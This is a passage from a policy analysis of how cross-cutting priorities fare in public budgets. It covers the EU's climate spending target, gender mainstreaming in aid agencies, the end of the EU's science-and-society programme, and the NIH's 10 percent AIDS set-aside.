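The EU soon tried the method on the Recovery and Resilience Facility, a new fund of about €650 billion for member states, created in response to the COVID-19 pandemic. Agence Europe's *NextGenerationEU recovery plan less green than it seems* explained that the law required each country to devote at least 37 percent of its share to climate action. The law also barred measures that do significant harm to the environment, which partly made up for the lack of a negative coefficient. Countries could still fund some fossil fuel projects in exceptional cases.

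The Commission reported that countries would spend €276 billion, or 42.5 percent of the fund, on climate action. The auditors put the true amount at least €34.5 billion lower, according to Table.Media's *EU Court of Auditors warns* (2024). That would reduce the share to about 37 percent, roughly the legal minimum. The overstatement was about an eighth of the reported total, compared with the third that the auditors had found in the ordinary budget. They had examined the plans of only four countries, Croatia, Greece, Portugal and Slovakia, according to The Conservative, and their estimate was again a minimum.

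The auditors had more trouble establishing what the money achieved, and subtitled *Green transition* (2024) "Unclear contribution from the Recovery and Resilience Facility". The EU normally covers part of a project's costs, but this fund pays countries for reaching agreed milestones, as the auditors explained in an article reproduced by IEU Monitoring (2024). The Commission calculates the climate share in advance from the estimated costs in each national plan, and a milestone may have no clear link to the climate.

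Spending also lagged far behind the plans. Another of the auditors' releases on IEU Monitoring (2024) showed that by the end of 2023, countries had drawn less than a third of the planned money, and only about half of what they had received had reportedly reached the companies, households and public bodies it was meant for. The 42.5 percent share therefore mostly described intended spending.

### Whether the target changed spending

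The best argument for the target is that it reached budgets LIFE could never have influenced. Even by the auditors' count, the EU spent €144 billion on climate action between 2014 and 2020, nearly 27 times LIFE's current budget. A small environment programme cannot change the conditions for farm subsidies or control how regions use their development money.

That €144 billion does not measure how much the target increased climate spending. The EU would have built many of the same railways anyway, and nobody has a reliable estimate of what it would have spent on the climate without a target. The auditors checked whether the tags were right, not whether the target led to extra spending.

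The target probably had the most effect where a law turned it into a minimum share for a particular fund, though the evidence is indirect. The European Regional Development Fund, the main fund for poorer regions, had to devote at least 12 to 20 percent of its money to the low-carbon economy, and a regional plan that ignored this rule would have been unacceptable. A study for the European Parliament found that the coefficients for the regional funds generally matched what the projects contributed. The Commission also publishes the climate figures for each of these funds by country and programme, so outsiders can check them.

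A legal minimum did not by itself prevent overstated climate spending. The law required the rural development fund to spend at least 30 percent on climate and the environment and also fixed its coefficients, yet the fund produced some of the largest overstatements. Fixing a coefficient in law stops officials from changing it later but does not ensure that it is accurate to begin with.

Transport provides the clearest sign that spending can be tagged as climate-related without changing what gets funded. The Connecting Europe Facility had no climate target of its own for 2014 to 2020, and projects did not have to meet any climate criteria to be approved. By value, only 4 percent of its transport projects had sustainable and efficient transport as their main objective. The Commission could still report €21 billion of climate spending from the programme.

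EU emissions fell over these years, and in 2019 they were 24 percent below their 1990 level, ahead of the 20 percent goal for 2020. This is weak evidence that the spending target reduced emissions, because the Commission credited most national energy savings to efficiency obligations and energy taxes, not to public investment.

The target probably shifted some regional spending toward climate and made much less difference to spending on farming and transport. Missing the target had no obvious consequence for the Commission. The auditors could recommend changes, as American auditors had done with nanotechnology, but the Commission was free to reject them.

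### The budget after 2027 and the end of LIFE

In July 2025 the European Commission proposed a budget of nearly €2 trillion for 2028 to 2034, with 35 percent for climate and the environment. In an answer to the European Parliament, the Commission valued that share at over €700 billion. The 35 percent also covers other environmental spending, such as restoring nature, so it is not directly comparable with the current 30 percent for climate.

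Most of the money would go through two large funds, one for national and regional plans and the other for industrial competitiveness. Each would have a target of 43 percent, according to Trinomics' *How fit for purpose is the EU's 2028-2034 MFF*. The targets for the main programmes, listed in a table in Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *The 2028-2034 EU long-term budget* (2025), add up to €660 billion. The overall target requires €695 billion, so no programme is responsible for the remaining €35 billion.

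LIFE would no longer be a separate programme. The Commission says the two large funds can pay for the same activities and so ensure continuity. Friends of the Earth Europe's *EU long-term budget* objected that the competitiveness fund would merge 14 budget lines, including LIFE, with subjects as distant as defence and space. The European Environmental Bureau, a federation of environmental groups, warned in October 2026 that many national authorities rely on LIFE to carry out EU nature law, and called for it to be restored as a separate programme.

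The European Parliament's budget committee proposed a compromise in which LIFE would no longer be a separate programme but would keep ring-fenced funding. EUbusiness' *Parliament's budget committee backs LIFE but fails on climate and nature* reported that the committee wants to reserve €3 billion for LIFE activities in the competitiveness fund and €2.4 billion in the EU Facility, another part of the proposed budget. The total of €5.4 billion equals the size of the present programme, but it would buy less because prices will have risen by 2028.

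National governments have treated the two tracks differently. A draft from Cyprus, which chaired the governments' negotiations in the first half of 2026, kept the 35 percent target but reserved nothing for LIFE, according to a statement by the conservation group WWF in EUbusiness, *Council presidency's budget proposal offers modest progress for climate and nature funding* (2026). The European Environmental Bureau calculated that a later draft from Ireland would take €24 billion from the EU Facility. Governments may find a broad target easier to keep than a dedicated programme because existing spending can count towards the target, while money reserved for LIFE is unavailable to anyone else.

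The rules on what counts as climate spending have barely improved. In June 2026 the member states backed a single set of tracking rules for the whole budget, which should make it less likely that similar railways receive different tags. But they did not tighten the definition, as WWF complained in EUbusiness' *Council backs boost for nature and climate in EU budget spending* (2026). WWF expects the climate budget to keep paying for airport expansions and roads unless the definition changes. The governments also exempted migration and border management from the rule against significant harm. The European Parliament will not adopt its position on these rules before the end of 2026.

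The size of the budget is also undecided. In November 2026 António Costa, who chairs the meetings of national leaders, proposed cutting the Commission's total by 10 percent, according to The New Union Post's *Costa's 2028-2034 MFF nego box further cuts Global Europe* (2026). If leaders accepted that cut and kept the 35 percent target, climate and environment spending would fall by about €70 billion without a vote to reduce it. The European Parliament's lead negotiators rejected the draft as too small, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Parliament clashes with Council over budget cuts in long-term plan* (2026).

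National leaders then ended more than 12 hours of talks on 27 November without a deal, according to the Associated Press in ABC News' *A Ukraine loan is in limbo after EU budget talks stall* (2026). They will try again on 17 and 18 December. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, has said he will be unable to negotiate after the end of the year because France elects a new president in April. Neither the 35 percent target nor the end of LIFE is final until the leaders and the Parliament agree.

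## Gender mainstreaming in development agencies and the European Union

The EU has also tried to promote equality between women and men across its whole budget. This strategy, called gender mainstreaming, came from the 1995 United Nations women's conference in Beijing, after which nearly every aid agency adopted it. The UN defined it in 1997 as assessing how any planned law, policy or programme would affect women and men, and acting on the findings from design through to evaluation. The planners of an irrigation scheme, for example, would ask who owns the land and who carries the water before deciding where to dig. Gender mainstreaming is probably the most thoroughly evaluated attempt to spread one priority across whole organisations.

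Gender mainstreaming was partly a reaction against separate programmes. From the 1970s many agencies had special offices and projects for women, but these often had little influence. The women's office at USAID, the American aid agency, had $1 million a year or less to bring women into all of the agency's work. It could urge colleagues to act but had no project money to offer them. Mainstreaming was meant to make gender everyone's responsibility, although the UN said it did not replace specialist units or programmes for women.

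### Twenty-six evaluations

Risby and Todd (2011) synthesised two decades of evidence for the African Development Bank's evaluation department in *Mainstreaming Gender Equality: A Road to Results or a Road to Nowhere?* They started with about 100 evaluations and kept 26 that examined gender across a whole agency or theme. They excluded evaluations of single projects, managers' reviews of their own work and academic studies. All 26 were in English, and none came from the African Development Bank, which had never evaluated its own record on gender. This selection suits a study of organisations, but it may have left out successful individual projects.

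All 26 evaluations discussed leadership, and most found it weak or short-lived. Sixteen cited competing priorities as a reason, and one summed up the staff's view as "When you have 50 priorities, you have none." Senior managers were enthusiastic around the time of the Beijing conference, but by the end of the 1990s they had moved on to poverty targets and other new causes.

Twenty evaluations stressed the importance of incentives, which hardly any agency offered. At UNICEF, evaluators interviewed 94 people who were not official gender contacts and found only two with gender equality among their key assignments. In Kenya, some district road engineers found their gender training "a real eye-opener", but their performance contracts measured the quality of roads. Their trainers did not expect them to champion the subject, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model would predict that they wouldn't.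 Staff at the World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency, copied stock phrases from the gender policy into their performance reports, so nobody could tell who had the skills.

Most evaluators thought gender mainstreaming had too little money, but few could say how much it had, because many agencies had no budget line for gender. Staff numbers were easier to find. In May 2009 the World Bank had 16 people formally assigned to gender and 267 to the environment. At other agencies the work often fell to junior or part-time staff. The European Commission cut its main fund for gender mainstreaming just as its programme of action was due to start.

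Monitoring was equally poor. Canada's aid agency required a gender analysis, a study of how a project would affect women and men, but only about one project in ten complied. Of all its projects, 23 percent had no analysis and 67 percent had one that fell short of the agency's policy. Staff saw little reason to work on gender when results were not recorded, so they produced few results.

Most of the evaluators had to study procedures because they lacked the data to measure changes in women's lives. Risby and Todd's synthesis therefore provides strong evidence that agencies had not carried out the strategy, but much weaker evidence about what it would have achieved if they had.

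### How a commitment evaporates

Evaluators use the term "policy evaporation" when a commitment made at headquarters is lost before it reaches projects. Norway's aid agency, Norad, is a well-documented example. Norway adopted a strategy for women and gender equality in 1997, and then an action plan. Norad set up a network of gender contacts in its regional departments, trained staff in 1999 and 2000, and published a handbook.

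By 2004 the network had disintegrated because its members had no status, no clear mandate and no support from managers. The official manual for Norwegian aid staff did not mention the handbook. Evaluators who looked for the action plan in 2005 concluded that it had "died a quiet death". They could not find it in Norad's archive, and a former gender adviser had to tell them about it.

In 2001 and 2002 Norad chose private-sector development as an area where it should do more for women, and added gender to the standard instructions for all its studies on the subject. The studies generally mentioned women when describing the problem but proposed no activities for them.

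In this account, the strategy disappeared through many small omissions, without anyone deciding to abandon it. Norad later tried again with new action plans, but managers resisted separate planning and reporting on gender, and nobody could make them comply.

The African Development Bank had the same problem after it published the synthesis. In its 2014 action plan, the bank wrote that policy evaporation had affected "most, if not all, development organizations". The African Development Bank (2020) also acknowledged that a project could count as having mainstreamed gender even if it took only nominal actions and made no noticeable difference to women.

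### An EU priority without a total

The European Court of Auditors' *Gender mainstreaming in the EU budget* (special report 10/2021) examined five funds that made up 66 percent of the 2014 to 2020 budget. The funds covered employment, regional development, rural development, farm subsidies and Erasmus+, which pays for study and training abroad. The EU's treaties oblige it to promote equality between women and men in everything it does, but only four of its 58 spending programmes had gender equality as an explicit objective. Of more than 1,000 performance indicators, 29 concerned gender.

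The auditors could not establish how much the EU spent on gender equality. Only ten programmes gave an estimate, and the Commission's departments had used different methods, so the auditors could not add up the figures. The EU's gender equality institute had developed a tracking system for the regional and social funds, and several countries had tested it, but the Commission strongly advised the institute not to publish it. In November 2020 the Commission agreed to develop its own method and to test it on some programmes by January 2023.

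The worst gap was in farm subsidies, the largest programme at over €300 billion, where the Commission did not know what share of the money went to women. In Sweden in 2019, women were 16 percent of applicants but received 7 percent of the payments. This does not prove discrimination, since the subsidies depend on land area and women tend to have smaller farms, but nobody had analysed whether the subsidies were reinforcing that inequality. National authorities could do little about it. The Spanish region of Andalusia used about 90 percent of its budget programmes to promote gender equality, but had to leave out farm subsidies because EU rules fixed how it paid them.

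Detailed legal duties made a difference. The law on the regional, rural and social funds required governments to consider gender at each stage, and all 12 programmes that the auditors examined in Spain and Romania included a gender analysis. Attention then faded, much as it had at Norad, and the programmes' later reports listed activities to promote equality but gave no results.

The auditors could expose the overstated climate spending in the same budget only because there was a total to check. There was no such total for gender. The auditors found in a wider audit in 2022 that gender was the least well covered of the EU's cross-cutting priorities, according to EUobserver's *Gender equality least-included goal in EU budget, auditors find*.

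### The OECD gender marker

Since 1997 the OECD has asked aid donors to score each project for gender equality using a common marker, similar to its Rio markers for the environment. The OECD (2025) defines three scores in its handbook on the marker.

| Score | Meaning | Example | Share of aid, 2023–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, not targeted | The donor checked the project and found no gender objective | A railway whose planners studied its effects on women but took no action | about 52% |
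| 1, significant | Gender equality is a deliberate objective but not the main reason for the project | A metro line with safer lighting and shop spaces for women's businesses | 44.1% |
| 2, principal | The donor would not have funded the project without its gender objective | A project to prevent gender-based violence in a war zone | 4.1% |

The shares come from Focus 2030's *Which countries support gender equality in their Official Development Assistance?* (2024), updated in March 2026, and cover aid that donors can assign to a particular purpose. They amount to about $65 billion a year for "significant" projects and $6 billion for "principal" ones. Another Focus 2030 page gives slightly lower shares, 42.1 and 3.9 percent.

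The $65 billion greatly overstates what donors spend on gender equality itself, because the marker counts a project's entire budget. If a donor spends $1.5 million on modernising schools and scores the programme 1 because it includes dormitories for girls, the full amount counts, including the money for computers and classrooms. The EU's climate method would have counted 40 percent of it. The OECD chose this rule to keep scoring simple, and describes the resulting total as an estimate. Like the climate tags, the marker records what a project intends to do and doesn't measure what it achieves.

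Grabowski and Essick (2020) compared the scores with project documents in *Are They Really Gender Equality Projects?*, a report for the charity Oxfam. They examined 72 projects from seven donors, worth over $6 billion in reported gender equality funding. About a quarter had the wrong score, and only two met all of the OECD's minimum criteria, which include a gender analysis, at least one explicit gender objective and a commitment to report results.

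Grabowski and Essick used only published documents, so a donor that had done a gender analysis but kept it private would have looked worse than it was. Because they also chose some donors for their feminist rhetoric, the error rate may not apply to all aid. Even so, outsiders cannot check the score of a project that has no published objective or indicator.

The same study listed the shares for 2017, when 3.8 percent of aid was "principal" and 34.9 percent "significant". Nearly all the growth since then has been in the "significant" class, where relabelling is easiest. Some of that growth may reflect real change. The share of energy aid with a gender objective rose from 4 percent in 2014 to 49 percent in 2024, according to the OECD's *ODA for gender equality is plummeting* (2026), and a small women's fund probably could not have reached so many power projects. But the marker does not show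 how many of those projects changed more than their paperwork.

### Agencies that kept specialists and agencies that lost them

The OECD recommends the twin-track approach, in which an agency runs dedicated projects for women and mainstreams gender in all its other work. In the fullest form of this approach, the agency also has a central gender unit and specialists in its other departments, both with their own funds.

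Britain's former aid ministry, DFID, shows how gender can be neglected without the dedicated track. It gave responsibility for gender to its social development advisers, who were busy with poverty targets. In the late 1990s it also ended compulsory gender training and planned to cover the subject in its other courses. Evaluators later visited three country offices and found no one who remembered receiving gender training. The World Food Programme closed its gender unit, and many staff saw this as a dramatic sign that gender had become less important. But they also described a decline that had begun earlier, so the closure may have been as much a result of that decline as a cause of it.

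Australia's aid agency, by contrast, increased its gender specialists from one to six, including one at director level. It also made senior and middle managers directly responsible and required annual reviews of its gender plans. Risby and Todd identified it as the only agency to report stronger resources, procedures and accountability together. However, much of the evidence came from the agency's own performance report, and it concerned procedures more than results for women. In the European Commission, the development department was one of only two with a dedicated gender unit, and it also made gender an objective across its whole policy area. Agencies that care about gender are more likely to keep such units, so these comparisons cannot show how much the units themselves achieved.

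Specialists alone were not enough. In Swedish embassies, colleagues treated gender as the official contact's job and did little themselves. This supports the worry that a safety institute could make other AI programmes less careful. The Asian Development Bank had more success when it used trust funds to hire local gender experts in six countries. Governments and visiting staff found these experts valuable, but the trust funds were temporary, and the bank's evaluators doubted that the posts would last.

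Recent aid cuts give a rough test of whether dedicated funding is safer than mainstreamed funding. Between 2023 and 2024, aid with gender objectives fell by 13 percent, compared with 8.3 percent for aid as a whole. By Focus 2030's count, funding for projects devoted to gender (marked "principal") fell by 6.5 percent, less than the 14 percent fall for projects that included it among other aims (marked "significant"). Yet funding for women's rights organisations fell by 28 percent, from $799 million to $578 million, even though it has its own reporting code, which made the cut easy to see.

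### Whether mainstreaming was ever properly tried

Defenders of mainstreaming can argue that agencies never carried it out. The UN had asked for committed leaders, extra money and specialist units, but most agencies provided manuals and checklists. Risby and Todd warned that the usual remedy, better incentives and accountability, was "almost entirely hypothetical", since no agency had a complete system to evaluate. That also means nobody can say such a system would have failed.

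This defence weakens as the same failures recur. World Bank evaluators found nearly identical problems in 1995, 2005 and 2010. Most organisations may be unable to sustain a strategy that works only if every manager keeps one priority in mind for decades while new priorities keep arriving. Risby and Todd suggested concentrating on education and health, where gender work had made some progress, and adding other sectors gradually. The Center for Global Development, a research group, similarly argues that when development banks mainstream gender everywhere, they favour breadth over depth and have often come to treat mainstreaming as an end in itself.

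The Asian Development Bank is the closest thing to a test of gender mainstreaming, because it now includes gender measures in most projects and rates their results on completion. Its evaluators still found that the depth of project designs "often falls short", according to DevelopmentAid's *Independent Evaluation report urges ADB to deepen gender equality initiatives*. This is evidence against the idea that mainstreaming lacked only procedures. But the evaluators also found that staff had limited familiarity with gender equality, so a defender of mainstreaming could still blame execution.

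In a better test, an agency would introduce the full system, with trained specialists, a budget and consequences for managers, in some country offices before others, ideally in random order. If execution was the problem, women should benefit more in the offices that start early, including from roads and power projects, and the gains should last after a director leaves. If only the paperwork improves in those offices, or if dedicated projects achieve more with the same money, the problem is mainstreaming itself. The agency would have to measure results independently of its own gender scores, using data on women's incomes, safety and access to services that most agencies have never collected systematically.

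## The European science-and-society programme that lost its own budget

Science with and for Society (SwafS) was a small part of Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme for 2014 to 2020. It paid for work on research ethics, science education and public involvement in science, and gender equality was also among its aims. According to *A new Horizon for Society?* (Meier and Byland, 2020), the EU had kept a separate budget for such work since 2002, under three successive names, and that budget had grown from €80 million to €330 million and then to €462 million. Horizon Europe, which replaced Horizon 2020 in 2021, has no such programme.

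SwafS received about 0.6 percent of Horizon 2020's budget of nearly €80 billion. The EU also used the other half of the twin-track approach by making "responsible research and innovation" (RRI) a cross-cutting issue in the law behind Horizon 2020, so every part of the programme had to promote it.

### What the duty asked of a project

The European Commission divided RRI into six "keys": research ethics, public engagement, gender equality, open access, science education and governance. Suppose a team is developing a robot that lifts hospital patients. Under research ethics, the team would get proper consent from the patients who try the robot and consider whether society would accept it. For public engagement, it would let nurses and patients influence the design. Gender equality covers both who works on the team and whether the robot suits women as well as men. Open access means publishing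 the results free for anyone to read. For science education, the team might teach schoolchildren about robotics, and for governance, its university might change its rules so that these practices outlast the project.

Some early advocates had wanted much more, including a public say in what innovation is for. *An unfinished journey?* (Owen, von Schomberg and Macnaghten, 2021) explains that the keys were mostly existing themes of the earlier science-and-society programme. Keeping them gave the programme and its staff continuity, and researchers already understood them. But it also meant that much of the new duty consisted of old activities under a new name.

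In practice, applicants had to address RRI only if the call for proposals mentioned it. In 2016 and 2017, 16 of 22 thematic work programmes mentioned it, up from six in the previous two years. The Commission also earmarked about €0.5 billion for RRI in two other parts of Horizon 2020. But a former chair of the programme's expert advisory group suggested that RRI might be "an emperor without clothes". Meier and Byland found that applicants and evaluators did not always know what RRI meant for a particular call, and that nobody adequately checked whether projects kept their promises.

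### From policy papers to 13,644 projects

Novitzky, Bernstein and colleagues (2020) traced the duty from EU policy to individual research projects in *Improve Alignment Of Research Policy And Societal Values*, published in Science. They read documents from 19 parts of Horizon 2020, from policy statements to the criteria for scoring proposals, and interviewed 257 people. They then used software to search the stated objectives of 13,644 projects for keywords, with 10 to 12 for each of the six keys.

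Responsible research and innovation (RRI) was visible in the strategies, less so in the calls for proposals and largely absent from the scoring criteria, a pattern that evaluators of aid agencies would call policy evaporation. Applicants therefore had little consistent reason to take RRI seriously. Many interviewees understood it only superficially, and few project objectives dealt with it in any depth. Novitzky and colleagues also cited a survey of more than 3,100 EU-funded researchers, most of whom were unfamiliar with the concept.

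The keyword search probably missed some responsible research, because a project's stated objectives are only a short summary and a team can consult patients without mentioning it there. Novitzky and colleagues acknowledged that researchers can also behave responsibly without knowing the Commission's term for it. The evidence from the scoring criteria is stronger because it doesn't depend on keywords or on what researchers remember.

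The Commission's own count also showed an uneven spread. Its project officers flagged projects in which citizens, civil society groups or other outsiders helped shape the research. By January 2020 they had flagged four in five SwafS projects, but only 11 percent of projects across Horizon 2020. At the European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research, the figure was 0.3 percent. The flags mainly covered public engagement, so a project with ethics or gender work could go uncounted.

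By another measure, RRI covered far more spending than the SwafS budget. Novitzky and colleagues reported that more than 1,100 projects, worth €1.88 billion, were related to some aspect of RRI. That total does not separate spending on ethics or public engagement from spending on ordinary technical work.

### Why researchers resisted some duties and accepted others

*Challenges in the implementation of responsible research and innovation across Horizon 2020* (Tabarés, Loeber and colleagues, 2022) examined the causes in eight parts of the programme, using policy documents and 112 interviews. It identified scarce resources, an unclear concept, and conflicts with economic goals and scientific culture. The ERC, for example, had €13 billion and selected projects solely for scientific excellence. Many interviewees, especially those who coached applicants, worried that RRI would dilute this principle.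 One complained that it used up half a page of the application that a researcher needed to show how good the science was, an example of the competition between the two tasks in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

Applicants to the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions, which support researchers' training and careers, had to list ethical issues in a table. A separate board reviewed ethics, and the programme told its ordinary evaluators not to consider it. This left ethics to specialists, but interviewees said it also encouraged applicants to treat ethics as form-filling.

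Open access did much better. Grant contracts required researchers to make every peer-reviewed article from a project free to read, though some could wait until six or 12 months after publication. Meier and Byland described open access as a widely accepted example of successful mainstreaming. Checking whether an article is free to read is much easier than checking whether a project let the public influence its research. One adviser told Tabarés and colleagues that applicants who promised to involve the public mostly described communicating with it.

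### The Commission's evaluation

The European Commission's *Ex-post evaluation of Horizon 2020* (2024) listed 15 cross-cutting issues, including RRI, climate change, small businesses and international cooperation. It concluded that promoting such issues "without dedicated budgets or instruments" had caused problems. Some issues had nobody to drive them forward, and others had no indicators of progress. This general finding does not fit RRI exactly, because RRI had the SwafS programme to support it.

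SwafS's main indicator was the number of institutional changes it promoted, such as new ethics committees. It promoted 381, against a target of 100. But the Commission had no baseline for judging whether 100 was ambitious, and it counted changes by individual scientists alongside those by whole organisations. More concretely, 206 organisations drew up gender equality plans through SwafS projects. Neither figure measures how much the research itself changed.

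The Commission used this success as a reason to end the programme. Meier and Byland reported its position that SwafS had already served as a catalyst for change, so continuing it would not be effective, and that Horizon Europe would apply the lessons and toolkits from SwafS throughout its work. As an example of how far the subject had spread, Horizon 2020 as a whole already had six times as many citizen science projects, in which members of the public help do the research, as SwafS had. This is weak evidence, because Horizon 2020 had about 170 times as much money.

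Political priorities had also changed. Carlos Moedas, who became research commissioner mid-decade, promoted "open science", which meant sharing data and results early and collaborating more closely, including with citizens. Owen and two colleagues wrote that support for a more ambitious version of RRI had already become limited among the research department's leaders. All three were early advocates of RRI, and one of them, von Schomberg, worked at the Commission, so they knew the events well but were hardly neutral.

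### What remained after 2020

Horizon Europe also stopped treating RRI as a cross-cutting issue. The term survived as one of the programme's operational objectives and in a non-binding introductory clause, while gender equality, ethics and open science continued as separate priorities. Because the EU removed the dedicated budget line and broke up the wider duty at the same time, it is hard to isolate the effect of losing the money.

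Most of the old subjects moved to a budget for reforming Europe's research system. SiS.net's *SwafS areas in Horizon Europe* (2021), a factsheet from the network of national advisers on SwafS, put this budget at €438 million, slightly less than SwafS had received. It had to cover 14 lines of activity, including foresight and international cooperation. SiS.net found SwafS subjects in five of the lines, while Meier and Byland counted seven or eight. If all 14 had equal shares, the lines with SwafS subjects would receive between €156 million and €250 million, or roughly a third to a half of the former budget, though the actual division may be quite different. SiS.net forecast about 20 calls on these subjects in the first two-year work programme.

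The specialist staff had begun to leave much earlier, even though the programme had its own budget line and that budget was growing. Von Schomberg left the responsible department in 2012, before Horizon 2020 began, and others soon followed. Owen and colleagues thought the remaining staff lacked the expertise and support to develop the policy much further. In June 2019 the Commission merged the SwafS unit with the one for open access, leaving a smaller "Science in Society" team within the merged unit.

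Staff turnover was high across the Commission's research department. About 27 percent of its staff were on contracts that lasted at most six years, while a research programme ran for seven. The Commission concluded in its evaluation that the department lost knowledge quickly as a result. Nobody seems to have published how many people worked on RRI before and after SwafS closed, so the effect of the closure cannot be separated from that of the general turnover.

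The national advisers had helped applicants find suitable calls across Horizon 2020. The EU funded their network, SiS.net, and then extended it, according to *Network of Science with and for Society National Contact Points 2019-2020*, an entry in the Commission's project database, CORDIS. For Horizon Europe, SiS.net expected governments to appoint advisers for the broader field of research reform instead.

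Some projects continued for years on SwafS money. ENLIGHT, an alliance of ten universities, ran a SwafS-funded project from 2021 to August 2024. Early data from Horizon Europe could miss part of the loss because the old programme was still paying for people and networks.

There also seems to be no repeat of Novitzky's study for Horizon Europe. The European Commission's 2025 interim evaluation examines the uptake of research in society, but new knowledge can spread widely even if the researchers never consulted the public or thought about ethics. No one has measured whether projects became more or less responsible after SwafS ended.

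### The social sciences after their own programme ended

The EU had earlier closed a separate research programme for the social sciences and humanities. In 2014 it began to include these subjects throughout Horizon 2020 instead, and the Commission has monitored the results since. Officials flag the call topics that social scientists should contribute to, then count the partners and money in the resulting projects.

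| | Horizon 2020 | Horizon Europe, 2021–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Topics flagged for social sciences | more than 40% | around 40% |
| Budget allocated to flagged topics | 33% | 41% |
| Projects with a social science partner | 71–86% | 88% |

The Horizon Europe figures and the 33 percent for Horizon 2020 come from ERA Portal Austria's *New report looks at SSH integration* (2025). The Horizon 2020 range for partners comes from the Research Council of Finland's *Social sciences and humanities played an important role* and covers only projects on flagged topics. The share of flagged topics comes from Kania (2019), whose results predate the end of the programme.

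Kania reported that social scientists received just over 20 percent of the money in flagged topics. Since those topics received 33 percent of the budget, social scientists would have received about 7 percent of the budget. A funder that announced only the 33 percent would be making the same mistake as aid donors who count a whole school-building programme as gender equality spending.

Having a partner also does not show that anyone listened to them. In its fifth monitoring report, the Commission found clear progress in numbers but called for more effort on quality, according to WBC-RTI.info's *Quality of SSH integration is increasing, monitoring report finds*. In Horizon Europe, social-science involvement was 14 percent in digital technology, industry and space, compared with 21 percent in climate, energy and mobility. A full evaluation has to wait until after 2027. Even so, the annual counts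 let outsiders see where the social sciences are weak, and there are now no equivalent counts for RRI.

### Whether the small programme excused the rest

Another argument for closing SwafS, different from the Commission's, is that its existence let everyone else ignore the subject. That could explain why four out of five projects inside SwafS were flagged, compared with 11 percent overall. It also fits Owen and colleagues' account of digital research, where RRI specialists often worked in "sister projects" beside the technical teams and left no self-sustaining culture. But the gap could also arise because researchers interested in public engagement would naturally apply to SwafS. The ERC also had its own reasons for resisting RRI, which would remain whether or not SwafS existed.

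If SwafS had been an excuse, other programmes should have done more once it was gone. Nobody has shown that they did.

The argument for keeping SwafS is that it trained the people on whom the wider duty depended. By 2020 it had funded some 150 RRI projects, and RRI experts had briefed evaluators in other parts of Horizon 2020. The Commission's plan for Horizon Europe relied on toolkits that SwafS had funded. Owen and colleagues considered the community of researchers and practitioners perhaps the most lasting result of the effort. Many people who defended SwafS also received its grants, but they could still be right about where the expertise came from.

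This second argument is better supported by the evidence, though trained people were clearly not enough. For seven years SwafS produced experts and guidance, but most other programmes gave applicants little reason to use them. Horizon Europe gives open science stronger support by having evaluators consider it when they judge a proposal's scientific excellence. Applicants who neglect it can lose marks and perhaps the grant, a risk that Horizon 2020 applicants who neglected RRI seldom faced.

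## Percentage set-asides for AIDS and genome ethics at the US National Institutes of Health

The EU set its science-and-society budget separately for each research programme, and eventually chose not to have one. A percentage set-aside avoids these repeated decisions by fixing a priority's share in advance. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main medical research agency, has had two long-lived set-asides. From the early 1990s to 2015, it reserved about 10 percent of its whole budget for AIDS, the same share that a House committee later considered for nanotechnology risks. One of its institutes must still reserve at least 5 percent of its research budget for the ethical and legal questions that genome research raises.

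NIH consists of 27 institutes and centres, many of them devoted to a disease, an organ or a branch of science. Congress normally gives each institute its own budget and lets it decide how much to spend on particular diseases, as the Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (2026) explains. AIDS fitted this structure badly because its effects fall under several institutes. HIV, the virus that causes it, attacks the immune system, but patients also develop cancers, eye infections and damage to the heart and brain.

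NIH spread AIDS research widely. An Institute of Medicine study found that in 1990 the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases received 53 percent of NIH's AIDS funding and the National Cancer Institute 20 percent. AIDS already took up nearly a tenth of NIH's budget.

### An office with power over other institutes' money

NIH has had an Office of AIDS Research since 1988 to coordinate this scattered work. The law entitles the office to receive all of NIH's AIDS money directly and pass it on to the institutes. But in 1995, while expert panels were still reviewing all of NIH's AIDS research, the House Appropriations Committee voted to give the money straight to the institutes, The Scientist reported.

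The NIH Office of AIDS Research's *FY 2015 Trans-NIH Plan for HIV-Related Research* describes the compromise between NIH and Congress. Each institute's AIDS money would be part of its ordinary budget, but the office would decide the amount. AIDS research would also grow at about the same rate as the rest of NIH. It already had about a tenth of the budget, so equal growth kept its share the same. The 10 percent therefore seems to have come from what NIH was spending at the time, not from an estimate of what AIDS research needed.

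The office kept considerable powers. Every year it writes a plan, described in law as a "broad, binding statement of policies", for all AIDS research at NIH, and it must ensure the institutes spend their AIDS money accordingly. The institutes send it their proposals, each coded to an objective in the plan. The office tells each institute how much it will get for each approved initiative, starting from existing commitments instead of the previous year's total. The institutes still choose individual projects and report their AIDS spending to a central database every three months.

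The office can also move up to 3 percent of the AIDS money between institutes during the year, or $90 million on a budget of $3 billion. The coordinators of the US nanotechnology programme had no comparable power.

The office also reviewed its portfolio each year so that old projects were not funded out of habit. Jack Whitescarver, its director, described the review to NIH's advisers in June 2014, according to COSSA's *HIV/AIDS Research Portfolio Review Working Groups Submits Science Priorities Report* (2014). Staff looked at grants and contracts due to expire in the coming year and decided which no longer deserved AIDS money. The savings helped to pay for a new initiative to find a cure.

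### How institutes used up their share

Suppose an institute has $50 million for AIDS research but receives only $40 million worth of strong proposals. It can fund $10 million of weaker AIDS projects, or it can relabel $10 million of good immunology research that it would have funded anyway. Either way the institute spends its full $50 million, but relabelling adds no new AIDS research.

According to Science's *NIH drops special 10% set-aside for AIDS research* (December 2015), some NIH institutes stretched the definition of HIV research to use up their AIDS allocation, and others relaxed their quality standards. Some scientists did not know that their grants came from AIDS money.

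The annual review had not prevented this, probably because NIH lacked a common definition to review against. When the office began to examine the entire portfolio grant by grant in 2014, it struggled to decide which basic science was relevant to AIDS and found that the institutes coded their projects inconsistently. An outside working group was to settle disagreements between the office and the institutes.

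The working group wanted the office to intervene earlier, by taking a more active part in approving calls for proposals and assigning grants to institutes (Walensky and Auerbach, 2015, *Focusing National Institutes of Health HIV/AIDS Research for Maximum Population Impact*). An annual review can remove a badly chosen grant only when it comes up for renewal, after NIH has already paid for several years of work. The group also wanted a common policy for projects that only partly concerned AIDS.

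### The review of 2015

In August 2015, NIH director Francis Collins announced new priorities for AIDS research. *Statement on NIH Efforts to Focus Research to End the AIDS Pandemic* (Collins, 2015) gave preference to work on vaccines and other ways to reduce infections, better treatments, a cure, and the illnesses that accompany HIV. Basic science, research on health disparities, and training also qualified if they supported those aims.

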